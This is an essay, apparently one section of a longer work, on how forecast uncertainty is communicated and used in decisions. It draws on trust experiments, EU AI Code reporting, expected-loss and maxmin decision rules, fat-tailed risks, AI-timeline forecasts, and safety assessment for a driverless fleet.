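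METR's time horizon chart plots AI models by release date and shows each one's confidence interval as a vertical bar. In one version, the axis ended below the top of a bar, so part of the interval was missing.

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how misleading cropping can be. It runs from 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of about 12. On a logarithmic axis, the bar extends about twice as far above the estimate as below it. If the axis stopped at 24 hours, the upper part would look shorter than the lower one, and viewers would conclude that the estimate was more likely to be much too high than much too low. Cropping is somewhat excusable because the top of the bar mostly reflects METR's shortage of long tasks, but an arrow at the edge with the upper limit printed beside it would show the full range without taking up more room.

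*AI 2027* caused a different misunderstanding. Kokotajlo and his co-authors published it in April 2025 as a story in dated episodes, with AI taking over coding early in 2027. They considered 2027 roughly the most likely single year, but their medians were later. Many readers took the title as a prediction and treated the group's later dates as a retreat from it.

A story has to follow one path, so it works like a point estimate, in this case one close to a mode. In Brendan Halstead's August 2026 forecast, no calendar year has more than a 40% chance of being the year the Automated Coder arrives, so a story that picks any one year would probably have the wrong date. Stories help officials imagine what they might have to deal with, which percentiles don't, but stories would do less harm with the percentiles printed on the first page.

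### What readers do with a range

Experts often leave intervals out because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531 (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). Participants read short news texts about figures such as unemployment or the number of tigers in India. Some texts gave only the figure, some added a numerical range, and some added a remark that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

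Across the online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number slightly, and the verbal remark lowered it more than three times as much. The range had no detectable effect on trust in the people who produced the number. On the BBC site, the range affected neither kind of trust. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found much the same among 10,519 people who read COVID-19 statistics (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*). According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, however, 8% to 20% of participants in earlier American studies took a range as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence, though more took it as a sign of honesty and competence.

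One of the experiments used a range with nearly as large a ratio of top to bottom as the ranges for autonomous systems. About 1,200 people read that British unemployment had fallen, and some versions of the text gave a range of 17,000 to 215,000, whose top is about 13 times its bottom. Trust in the figure did not fall when the range appeared alongside the central estimate of 116,000. It fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale when the range appeared alone or when the text expressed it as "±99,000". Writing "an estimated 116,000" did not affect trust, but it did not make readers notice any uncertainty either.

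Readers were worse at judging width. In another experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved the range around an unemployment figure for some participants and doubled it for others. The three groups didn't differ significantly in how uncertain they thought the figure was. People seem to notice a range but not its width when they have nothing to compare it to.

For a regulator, better decisions matter more than trust. In *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, Grounds (2016) cites work by Joslyn and LeClerc as evidence that probabilities help people make decisions about the weather. In their 2012 study, participants played the manager of a road maintenance company who could pay to salt the roads or risk a penalty if they froze, which is the choice between C and p × L from the first section. Some participants saw only the forecast low temperature, and others also saw how uncertain it was. The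 second group salted more often when it was worth the cost and less often when it wasn't. Advice about whether to salt didn't improve decisions by itself, but advice together with the uncertainty estimate worked best. Grounds notes that it was unclear whether everyone benefits equally. The task was also easier than licensing a fleet, because the penalty was fixed and the probabilities were not in dispute.

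Neither line of research tested officials. Vivalt and Coville (2023) came closer in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, which tested 400 people recruited through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a hypothetical programme on school enrolment, then gave their probabilities again after seeing results from two studies, with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none.

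Bayes' theorem determines how far each person should have moved. If the prior and the study's error both follow bell curves, the weight on the new result is

weight = prior variance / (prior variance + variance of the result)

Suppose an official's prior has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. She should move her estimate about 80% of the way towards a result with a 95% confidence interval of ±2 points, but less than 40% of the way towards one with an interval of ±5 points.

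Vivalt and Coville found that people distinguish too little between precise and imprecise results. The evidence is mixed, since the most direct test was statistically significant in only one of its three versions. Their other estimates indicate that the typical participant gave new results more weight than their intervals justified. Participants also reacted more to good news than to bad. In a simulation with both biases, someone who had read six studies had a 95% credible interval 2.2 points wide instead of the correct 3.2.

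Participants did pay attention to interval width when they had money to allocate. In another part of the study, 308 of them divided real funds among cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that one person's choice would take effect. Those who saw wide intervals for cash transfers allocated 8.4 percentage points less to the transfers and 5.7 points more to research. That seems a sensible response, and it makes it hard to sustain repeated claims that policymakers simply ignore intervals.

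People also came closer to the Bayesian answer when the researchers showed them sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals. For a fleet, the closest thing to a sample size is the number of crashes. Officials might therefore learn more from "3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had 58" than from a rate ratio between 0.01 and 0.15, though the researchers didn't test this.

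Officials also have their own sense of what 90% means. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 probability estimates from 1,894 military and civilian officials attending advanced military courses, who came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They estimated the chance that statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Of the statements they gave a 90% chance, 57% were true. Two thirds of the officials Friedman scored for accuracy would have done better by answering 50% every time. Using words didn't help, as 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

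The survey collected quick answers and measured how officials form their own estimates, not how they read other people's. But an official who is right 57% of the time when 90% confident may well see an interval that honestly reflects the uncertainty as a sign of weak analysis. Officials who first spent about two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence gave noticeably more accurate answers.

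Friedman also asked some officials a question and others its reverse. For example, some estimated the chance that one armed group had killed more civilians than another, and others estimated the chance that it had killed fewer. The average probabilities for the two versions should have added up to 100%, but they came to 110% because officials leaned towards whichever possibility the question mentioned. A briefing that mentions only the 24% chance of a more dangerous fleet may have a similar effect, and adding the 76% chance of a safer one takes only a few words.

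### What European rules ask developers to report

AI developers that follow the European Union's Code of Practice now have to forecast their own progress. The Code is voluntary, but following it is one way to comply with the AI Act. Its rules for the most advanced models are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025. Under the chapter, developers define risk tiers, which are levels of dangerous capability. Measure 1.1 requires them to estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier their existing models have reached.

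The estimate may be a time range or a probability distribution and may draw on surveys and other people's forecasts. Developers have to justify it and state their assumptions and uncertainties. They send the unredacted framework to the EU's AI Office within five business days of confirming it, and reassess it at least once a year after a model reaches the market.

The wording lets developers give ranges or distributions but does not clearly exclude a single date. For the size of a risk rather than its timing, Measure 3.4 allows a probability distribution or a single word such as "moderate".

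METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, is more demanding. It has blanks for the chance of passing the current tier within a given number of months and for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the date this happens. It also has spaces for the justification, the assumptions and the sources of uncertainty. A developer who filled in every blank would give the AI Office a median, a range and a threshold probability.

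Staff at the AI Office then have to read it. When the Code came out, the independent experts who had led the chapter's drafting warned that the Office's staff were always working to urgent deadlines and that nobody was assigned to follow frontier developments. They recommended a dedicated foresight unit. The Office has since gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models. Mätzler (2026) reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

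A forecast of when a model will pass a tier also depends on where current models stand, and developers often publish test scores without intervals. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic complained that language model evaluators had largely ignored what other sciences know about analysing experiments. He recommended reporting a standard error with each score, and calculating it differently when questions come in related groups.

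Suppose a model passes 40 of 50 tasks. Its score is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. If the tasks come in ten families of five, and the model always passes or fails a whole family, the developer has only ten independent results, and the interval widens to between 49% and 94%.

Such a gap can change the tier. One of the tiers in METR's template begins when a model can complete, half the time, machine learning projects that take experts eight hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on its enlarged task set, 5 hours 20 minutes, looks safely below that, but the interval extended past 12 hours. (The comparison is rough, since METR's tasks include other kinds of software work.)

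Printing the interval wouldn't show whether the testers had gotten the model's best performance, which is one reason the Code also calls for a safety margin.

### A usable report on the fleet

A report for the city could fit on half a page. The version below gives the median with a numerical range, expresses results as crashes rather than ratios, and states the probabilities of being above and below the threshold. The numbers in its last paragraph come from multiplying the city's prior by the Poisson probability of the trial result.

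> Human drivers now cause 100 serious crashes a year in the city. With the fleet, the median forecast is 50, and there is a 90% chance that the long-run yearly average would be between 10 and 250. The fleet has a 76% chance of being safer than human drivers, in which case it would cause an average of 42 serious crashes a year, and a 24% chance of being more dangerous, in which case it would cause an average of 204. The average over both cases is 81. These figures assume that the forecasters' model is right and that the company doesn't change the software in ways that affect safety. They exclude minor crashes and any single fault that could disable many cars at once. A trial in which the fleet took over a tenth of the city's traffic for a year would narrow the range. Human drivers would cause about 10 serious crashes over the same distance. If the fleet caused 5, the 90% interval for the whole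 city would shrink to between 23 and 89 crashes a year, and the chance that the fleet is more dangerous would fall to about 2%.

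## Acting on the expected outcome across the whole interval

The half-page report on the fleet gives an average over all cases of 81 serious crashes a year, and human drivers now cause 100. People who act on the expected outcome would license the fleet on the strength of those two numbers. Their rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss, the average loss from an option with each possible outcome weighted by its probability:

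expected loss of a = ∫ L(a, r) p(r) dr

Here *a* is an option, *r* is a possible value of the rate ratio, L(a, r) is the loss if the city chooses *a* and the true ratio is *r*, and p(r) is the posterior. For the licence, the integral is 100 times the mean rate ratio of 0.81. The city therefore licenses the fleet, expecting about 19 fewer serious crashes a year and accepting a 24% chance that the decision will turn out badly.

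The formula has no separate term for the width of the interval. If the forecasters knew that the ratio was exactly 0.81, the expected loss and the decision would be the same. The width is therefore not a reason to act or to wait. Waiting has its own expected loss, in this case 19 crashes for each year of delay, and the city should accept that loss only if it will learn enough in the meantime to decide better.

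### The argument from consistency

A common defence of the rule is that luck evens out over many decisions, but that doesn't help a city that will license a fleet only once. Another argument, which the statistician Leonard Savage put in its best-known form in 1954, applies to single decisions too. The argument is that anyone who departs from the rule will make choices that conflict with one another.

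The simplest conflicts are between probabilities. In Friedman's survey of military and civilian officials, the average probabilities for a statement and its reverse added up to 110%. An official who held both averages and was willing to bet on them would pay $110 for two tickets, exactly one of which would return $100.

Conflicts between decisions are harder to notice. Suppose two city offices each have money for one road safety measure, and nobody knows whether drivers will obey a new kind of traffic signal.

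- The transport office can build barriers, which will certainly prevent 15 crashes, or put the signals at junctions, which will prevent 40 if drivers obey them and none if they don't. It builds the barriers.
- The schools office can hire crossing guards, who will certainly prevent 18 crashes, or put the signals near schools, which will prevent 30 if drivers obey them and none if they don't. It chooses the signals.

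Each choice looks reasonable by itself. Together they prevent 45 crashes if drivers obey the signals and 15 if they don't. If both offices had chosen the other way, the city would have prevented 58 or 18, more in either case. The city did worse because the transport office acted as if the chance of obedience were below 37.5%, while the schools office acted as if it were above 60%.

A city that keeps the weight of each possibility fixed across all its decisions can't end up in this position. Any alternative that was better in every case would also have a better weighted total, and the city would have chosen it. Given a few technical conditions, the converse also holds. If no alternative beats the city's choices in every case, then some set of weights would produce those choices. If we scale the weights to add up to 1, they work exactly like probabilities.

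This is a good argument for using one set of weights, but it doesn't establish which set. A city that always treated dangerous fleets as twice as likely as its forecasters thought would still be consistent. The argument also assumes that the losses are measured on a scale that allows adding them, and people who are more averse to unknown probabilities than to known ones reject some of its premises.

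### How width gets into the answer

Now suppose that the forecasters keep the median rate ratio at 0.5 but widen the 90% interval to run from 0.05 to 5. The standard deviation of the logarithm rises to ln 10 / 1.645 = 1.40, and the mean becomes

0.5 × exp(1.40² / 2) = 1.33

The city now expects 133 serious crashes a year with the fleet, 33 more than with human drivers, so it refuses the licence even though the fleet still has a 69% chance of being safer. The decision changes when each end of the interval is about a factor of 7 from the median.

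The reversal comes from skew. An error of a factor of ten is equally likely in either direction, but a fleet ten times better than the median prevents 45 more crashes a year, while one ten times worse adds 450. A forecaster who stretches both ends of the interval to be modest about what she knows therefore also raises the expected number of crashes, perhaps without noticing. If she had widened the interval by the same factor but kept the mean at 0.81, the median would have fallen to 0.30 and the city would still have licensed the fleet. A regulator who receives a revised, wider forecast should ask whether the forecasters meant to move the mean.

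Width also matters when losses grow faster than the quantity in the forecast. A hospital that can cope with 100 serious crashes a year may lose patients it would otherwise have saved if there are 150. Suppose the city's loss grows with the square of the number of crashes, and set the loss from human drivers at 1. A fleet that is equally likely to have a rate ratio of 0.3 or 1.3 has an expected loss of (0.09 + 1.69) / 2 = 0.89, so the city licenses it. If the two ratios are instead 0.1 and 1.5, the expected loss is 1.13 and the city refuses, even though both forecasts are symmetric with a mean of 0.8.

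A limit on losses has the opposite effect. If the fleet were guaranteed never to cause more than 400 serious crashes a year, the mean of the widened forecast would fall from 133 to 99, just low enough for the city to grant the licence.

### Planning for an unknown date

The same reasoning applies when the unknown is a date. The philosopher Toby Ord applies it to advanced AI in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to such AI. He forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, by which he roughly means AI that could take over the world if its goals were at odds with ours and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

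Ord thinks everyone should have a distribution of roughly this shape, because well-informed experts disagree and many of them have wide distributions themselves. Anyone with a narrow range has to assume that most of the others are wrong. Ord considers a single date worse than useless for planning. Even in Kokotajlo's forecast at the time, the most likely presidential term for the arrival had only a 35% chance.

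Ord warns against treating a wide range as permission to believe whichever date in it is most convenient, a mistake he considers common in government. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't erupt, because the experts find that credible too. At 20%, the mayor should pay for any precaution that costs less than a fifth of the loss it would prevent.

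The other mistake is to wait for the uncertainty to resolve. Ord expects it to last until the events arrive, when only crude responses will be left.

Considering the whole range of dates is especially important when a policy looks good or bad depending on when transformative AI arrives, because an official who assumes a single date will think the decision is easy. Ord's example is American export controls on AI chips. They may slow China down if transformative AI arrives soon, but if it arrives in 2035, they may have given China 13 years and a strong incentive to build a better chip industry of its own.

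Ord recommends that governments hedge by giving early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared for it. This is consistent with minimising expected loss, since an unprepared world has more to lose. Minimising expected loss also usually means dividing spending between periods, because the first money spent on a problem does more good than the last. If each doubling of spending on a given period adds the same benefit, the best split gives each period a share in proportion to its probability times the value of preparing for it. If early arrival has a 20% chance, it should get 20% of the money when preparation is equally valuable in both periods, a third when early preparation is twice as valuable, and half when it is four times as valuable.

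The portfolio should include slow projects. A book takes about five years to have any real influence, and Ord gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving in that time, so a new book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. It is worth writing if, before that discount, it would do at least 1.25 times as much good as a quicker project. New research fields, organisations and careers in government take at least as long, and some grow for decades. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for AI's possible arrival. He suspects that people who work on AI risk undervalue such projects, while governments do far too little about the possibility that transformative AI arrives early.

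Those figures depend on his distribution, which he published before METR's October assessment of Anthropic. By November, Lifland and his fellow forecasters all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. That is an earlier milestone than Ord's, but someone persuaded by their forecast might put the chance of transformative AI within five years at 60%. The book would then keep only 40% of its value, so it would have to do 2.5 times as much good as the quicker project. Some slow projects would do that much good, but far fewer.

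### Whether early arrival deserves most of the effort

Some people accept a wide distribution and still want most of the effort to go into preparing for early arrival. Few people are doing this work, so each can make more difference. Early arrival is also more dangerous because it leaves less time to make the systems safe. Plans for it can be specific, since the companies and officials involved will mostly be the ones we have now. If AI arrives late, much of the work will still be useful.

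Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) examines this argument by comparing worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. "Leverage" means how much good a given effort does if a particular date is the true one. For work against an AI takeover, leverage is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future that the work would save. That future is worth less if a small group of people would seize power even after a takeover was prevented, which is more likely, according to the note, when AI arrives suddenly.

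Two researchers each estimated this second factor, on a scale where 1 means a near-best future is certain if there is no takeover.

| Researcher | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Will | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

They disagree by a factor of about four, mostly because they differ greatly on how likely people with good enough values are to end up in charge. But only the ratios within each row matter for choosing a date, and in the two rows, lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point does 29% and 54% more good in 2035 than in 2027. Doing the same amount of good in 2027 would require lowering the risk by 1.3 to 1.5 points.

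Forethought suggests that experienced researchers who can start immediately focus on the early arrival of advanced AI. It advises funders to aim closer to 2035, because large sums take time to spend well. People who want to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, should perhaps aim for 2045, when a takeover is less likely to make their work pointless. The two researchers who made the estimates admit that on a different day they might have ranked 2027 first.

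Leverage still has to be multiplied by probability. If 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, the researcher needs a reduction of 2.6 to 3.1 points in 2027 to match a one-point reduction in 2035. If 2027 is twice as likely, 0.6 to 0.8 points is enough. The November forecasts are therefore at least as important as the arguments about leverage for people deciding what to work on now.

### When the tail decides

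In the widened forecast for the fleet, the 5% of outcomes above a rate ratio of 5 account for 54 of the 133 expected crashes. The hardest objection to minimising expected loss is that it depends heavily on such extreme outcomes, about which forecasters have the least data.

The objection comes from the economics of climate change. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, fitted two probability curves to the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. One has the thin tail of a bell curve, while the other has a fat tail, where the probability falls only as a power of the temperature. The chance of 10°C or more, which Weitzman considers a threat to civilisation, is less than one in a million with the thin tail and 1.4% with the fat one.

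We can do the same to the fleet. Keep the city's original forecast up to a rate ratio of 2.5, and replace the top 5% with a power law:

P(rate ratio > x) = 0.05 × (2.5 / x)^k

A smaller k means a fatter tail. All of the forecasts below have a median of 0.5, a 90% interval of 0.1 to 2.5 and a 24% chance that the fleet is more dangerous than people.

| Top 5% of the forecast | Chance of a rate ratio above 25 | Expected crashes a year | Decision |
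|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, as before | 0.003% | 81 | License |
| Power law, k = 2 | 0.05% | 85 | License |
| Power law, k = 1.5 | 0.16% | 98 | License |
| Power law, k = 1.2 | 0.32% | 135 | Refuse |
| Power law, k = 1 | 0.5% | Infinite | Refuse |

It would be hard to tell from experience which of these forecasts is right. By the rule of three, ruling out a 0.32% chance would take records from about 940 comparable fleets, none of which had proved that dangerous.

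*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) argues that fat tails are hard to avoid when people learn from limited experience. In the fleet example, the formula for the mean, 0.5 × exp(σ² / 2), assumes that the forecasters know σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm. If they think σ is equally likely to be 0.98 or 1.40, the mean is halfway between 0.81 and 1.33, or 1.07, and the city refuses. But they would have to estimate σ, for instance from how much earlier fleets differed from one another, and a finite number of fleets never rules out a large σ. With the kind of prior that Weitzman uses, the probability of a large σ falls only as a power of σ, while exp(σ² / 2) grows far faster. Averaging over σ therefore gives an infinite mean, however many fleets the forecasters have seen.

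Weitzman's own model concerns future consumption. His result, which he calls the dismal theorem, is that if nothing limits how bad a catastrophe can be, there is no limit to what society should give up now to have a little more for certain in the future. He knows that infinite answers are absurd and that capping the worst outcome removes them, but the answer then depends on the cap. In the last row of the table, capping the rate ratio at 10 gives 90 expected crashes, and capping it at 250 gives 130.

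William Nordhaus, who built one of the standard economic models of climate change, replied in several papers. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, points out that a fat tail isn't enough for the theorem. The harm also has to grow faster than the probability shrinks. He examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and found tails too thin for that, unless people are much more averse to risk than economists usually find. (Wars and commodity slumps may of course be a poor guide to a catastrophe without precedent.)

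Nordhaus also objects to the assumption that a total loss of consumption is infinitely bad. That assumption would oblige the world to spend $10 trillion on deflecting an asteroid even if the chance of impact were one in 10 to the power of a million. Weitzman had already answered an earlier version of this objection in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). Nordhaus used the same kind of utility function in his own climate model. Weitzman replied that if the function gives extreme results, then Nordhaus's moderate conclusions also depend on an assumption that nobody can check. The reply is fair, but it casts doubt on both sides' numbers.

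Nordhaus's more useful point for a regulator is that a decision depends on the difference in expected loss between the options, so a catastrophe that is equally likely under both doesn't change the comparison. If nothing could stop the very worst asteroids, they shouldn't affect how much we spend on asteroid defence. Likewise, a country considering restrictions on its own AI developers should count only the risk that the restrictions would remove, which may be small if developers abroad carry on.

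His example of building near an earthquake fault also suggests testing whether the recommendation stops changing as the city includes rarer and rarer events. If the city caps the fleet's harm at the 99th percentile of the lognormal forecast, it expects 78 crashes. A cap at the 99.9th percentile gives 80, and no cap gives 81. With the k = 1.2 tail, the figures are 88, 103 and 135, so the refusal depends on outcomes that have less than a 1% chance and involve more than 950 serious crashes a year. The city would surely take the fleet off the road before it did that much harm. Weitzman accepts that fat tails matter much less where the possible damage is limited, so the objection has little force for a fleet that a city can stop.

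Advanced AI may have no such limit, and Nordhaus lists "robotic enslavement" with asteroids among the events that might have a dominant tail. Suppose that delaying the release of an AI system costs $10 billion and would prevent a catastrophe costing $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output. Delay is then justified if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 10,000, so a regulator who puts it at 1 in 1,000 should delay and one who puts it at 1 in 100,000 should not. Showing from experience alone that the chance is below the threshold would take about 30,000 comparable releases without a catastrophe. Defenders of expected loss rightly point out that a regulator who allows the release without calculating is still acting as if the chance were below 1 in 10,000. But the probability that decides the case is still a judgement, and the calculation can't make it more reliable.

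## Acting on the unfavourable end of the interval

Suppose the regulator in the last example can't settle on one probability. Some advisers put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and others at 1 in 100,000, and the threshold for delaying the release, 1 in 10,000, lies between them. One response is to act on the higher estimate without trying to settle which is right. On this view, when the possible harm is grave and the probabilities rest on little evidence, a system must be acceptable even at the unfavourable end of the forecast. The regulator therefore uses 1 in 1,000 and delays the release.

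The unfavourable end of the city's interval is a rate ratio of 2.5, or 250 serious crashes a year, so the city refuses the licence it would have granted on the average of 81. This position is close to the precautionary principle, which in its usual form allows regulators to restrict something before scientists have established how dangerous it is.

### Betting on an unknown urn

The theory behind the position starts from a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Two urns hold 100 balls each, and every ball is red or black. Urn A has 50 of each colour, and nobody knows the mix in urn B. You win $100 if you correctly name the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Many people don't care which colour they bet on but would rather bet on urn A.

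No set of probabilities fits those choices. Someone who prefers to bet on black from urn A must think black has less than a 50% chance in urn B. The same preference for red implies red also has less than a 50% chance in urn B, yet the two chances must add up to 100%. Either these people are making a mistake, or they have a reason to treat an unknown probability differently from a known one.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proposed a rule that fits the choices. A person with too little information to form one prior considers a set of them. She works out the expected value of each option under every prior in the set and judges the option by the lowest:

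V(a) = min E_p[u(a)], over all priors p in the set C

Here *a* is an option and u(a) measures how good its result is. If she thinks that urn B holds between 40 and 60 black balls, a bet on black is worth $40, because there may be only 40 black balls. A bet on red is also worth $40, because there may be as many as 60 black balls. Either bet on urn A is worth $50.

Gilboa and Schmeidler also proved which conditions on a person's choices lead to this rule. Under the usual theory, if you prefer one option to another, you must still prefer it when both are mixed in a lottery with the same third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option's result is certain, because other mixtures can work as a hedge. For example, if you toss a coin to decide whether to bet on black or red from urn B, your chance of winning is exactly 50%, whatever the urn contains. Someone who dislikes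 unknown probabilities can therefore value the coin toss above either bet, which violates the usual condition. Anyone who accepts the weaker condition, is never averse to hedging and meets a few routine requirements will choose as if applying the rule to some set of priors.

The rule can lead someone to refuse a certain profit, a problem that recalls the argument from consistency. The woman who values each ticket at $40 will turn down a ticket for black from urn B at $45, and later a ticket for red at $45. Together they would have cost her $90 and returned $100 for certain. She would accept the two tickets if she considered them together, so the remedy is to judge related decisions jointly. Governments often can't do that, because separate departments make the decisions.

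The rule uses the worst prior rather than the worst outcome, so it can be milder than it sounds. Suppose the city's experts agree on the shape of the forecast but put the median rate ratio anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6. The mean is 1.61 times the median, so it ranges from 0.48 to 0.97. The city grants the licence, because even the most pessimistic expert expects fewer than 100 crashes. If another expert puts the median at 0.8, the worst mean is 1.29 and the city refuses. Refusing simply because the interval extends to 2.5 is the most severe version of the rule, because it amounts to admitting every prior that fits inside the interval, including one that puts all its probability on 2.5.

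### More confidence for higher stakes

Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, in *Climate Change Assessments*, call it "arguably too cautious" to consider only the worst prior. A less cautious rule takes a weighted average of the best and worst results. The fleet's best and worst rate ratios are 0.1 and 2.5, so under this rule the city would refuse if it gave the worst more than 37.5% of the weight.

Choosing which priors to include is a harder problem. The evidence doesn't strictly exclude a rate ratio of 20, and a city that considers everything the evidence allows will never license anything. If the city includes only the prior the forecasters prefer, it is minimising expected loss again.

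Bradley and his co-authors look for an answer in how confident people are in a probability. Most people would put the chance of heads at one half both for a coin that nobody has tossed and for one that has landed heads in about half of 1,000 tosses, but they would be far more confident about the second coin. An expected-loss calculation would treat the two coins alike because it takes no account of confidence. The IPCC reports confidence as well as probability. It has stated with "high confidence", for example, that a climate sensitivity below 1°C is "extremely unlikely".

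Hill (2013) argues in *Confidence and decision* that the more is at stake in a decision, the more confidence a person should have in a probability before relying on it. His example is a regional governor deciding whether to allow a factory whose fumes could damage nearby maize. The experts disagree somewhat, but the governor takes 1 in 100,000 as a fair upper limit on the chance that the fumes reach the fields, and he approves the factory. The project falls through, and the next applicant wants to grow genetically modified maize on the same land. The same weather would carry its pollen to other farms, so the probability is the same, but the benefits and the possible damage are both a thousand times larger. If the governor minimises expected loss, he has to approve the maize too, since multiplying both by a thousand doesn't change which option is better. Yet he hesitates, because he isn't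 sure enough of the 1 in 100,000 to risk contamination on that scale.

Hill restates the problem with an urn of a million balls. The governor knows that at least 990,000 are blue, and his advisers estimate that no more than ten are red. A small bet pays him $10,000 if he draws blue and costs him $1 million if he draws red. Its expected value is at least $9,989.90 if the advisers are right, but could be as low as minus $100 given only what he knows for certain. A large bet has the same odds but multiplies both amounts by a thousand. Hill thinks the governor can reasonably rely on his advisers' estimate for the small bet but not for the large one. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule doesn't allow this, because it uses the same set of priors whatever the stakes.

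Hill replaces the single set of priors with a series of nested sets. The decision-maker can be more confident that a larger set is wide enough, but fewer conclusions hold for every prior in it. The decision-maker chooses which set to use at each level of stakes and applies the least favourable prior in that set. Hill suggests a similar practice for statistics, such as using 90% intervals when little is at stake and 99% intervals when a lot is.

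The decision about the fleet can depend on which interval is used. The half-page report described a possible trial in which the fleet carries a tenth of the city's traffic for a year and causes 5 serious crashes. The table gives the upper end of the forecast interval for the whole city, in crashes a year, before and after that trial.

| Credible interval | Top before the trial | Top after the trial |
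|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97 | 62 |
| 90% | 250 | 89 |
| 95% | 340 | 99 |
| 99% | 620 | 120 |

Before the trial, any interval wider than about 52% extends above 100 crashes, so the exact choice of interval hardly matters. After the trial, a city that uses a 90% or 95% interval grants the licence, and one that uses a 99% interval refuses it.

Critics object that nothing in the evidence favours one of these cuts over another. Hill replies, in effect, that the cut is a value judgement about caution, which the decision-maker has to supply, as the city supplies the value of easier travel. That seems right, but it helps only if the city fixes the cut before it sees the forecast. Otherwise officials can pick the interval that gives them the answer they want.

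A Bayesian would object to the whole approach. Bradley and his co-authors quote the philosopher John Broome, who advises climate policymakers without firm probabilities to "stick with expected value theory" and do their best with the numbers. They answer that officials may reasonably refuse to base a grave decision on numbers that are mostly guesses. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (Hill, 2019) defends relying on confidence as a rational way to decide under severe uncertainty. *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* (Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, 2025) defends the related practice of giving a wider range to have more confidence in it, and blames the opposition on an "overzealous Bayesianism". The disagreement is mainly about whether a guessed probability is better than admitting that one has no single probability, and no experiment is likely to settle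 it.

### The most pessimistic prior for a driverless car

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply the idea of a worst prior to driverless cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, and call their method conservative Bayesian inference. They start from the premise that nobody has enough evidence to specify a complete prior for a car's death rate. Assessors usually pick a convenient distribution, which adds assumptions they can't justify.

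Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor for much less. In their main example she makes two statements:

- She is 90% sure, from simulations and checks of the design, that the developers have met their goal of a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers.
- She is certain that the death rate is at least 1 in 10^15 miles, because tyres and engines can fail even if the software is perfect.

Infinitely many priors fit these statements. The method finds the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence in the claim being tested, here that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. Zhao and colleagues prove that this prior always puts all its probability on two death rates, one for a good car and one for a bad car.

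If nobody has died during testing, the good car's death rate is exactly the developers' goal and the bad car's is just above the human rate. A much more dangerous car would probably have killed someone already, so a bad car that is only slightly worse than human drivers is the hardest to rule out. Let θ be the assessor's initial confidence that the developers met their goal, ε the goal and p the human death rate. After n miles without a death,

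confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

With θ at 0.9, ε at 1.09 × 10^−10 and p at 1.09 × 10^−8, confidence reaches 95% after 69 million miles. RAND's method requires 275 million. At Waymo's pace, the driving would take 17 weeks instead of 69.

The cautious method requires less driving because it also uses other evidence. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is good and needs 19 to 1, so the driving only has to roughly double the odds. If her initial confidence were 10%, she would start with odds of 1 to 9 and need 476 million miles. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes a message from Lorenzo Strigini, one of the method's developers, who still considers RAND's conclusion correct if accident-free mileage is the only evidence.

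A single death changes the calculation greatly, because the good car in the worst prior now has a death rate of 1 in 10^15 miles. A death at that rate would be almost impossible, so it is strong evidence that the car is the bad one. For the same target, the theorem now requires about 1.6 billion miles, compared with 435 million under RAND's method. Much of the increase comes from the assumed lower limit on the death rate, 1 in 10^15, which nobody can check by driving. Raising that limit a hundredfold, to 1 in 10^13, would cut the requirement to 1.1 billion miles.

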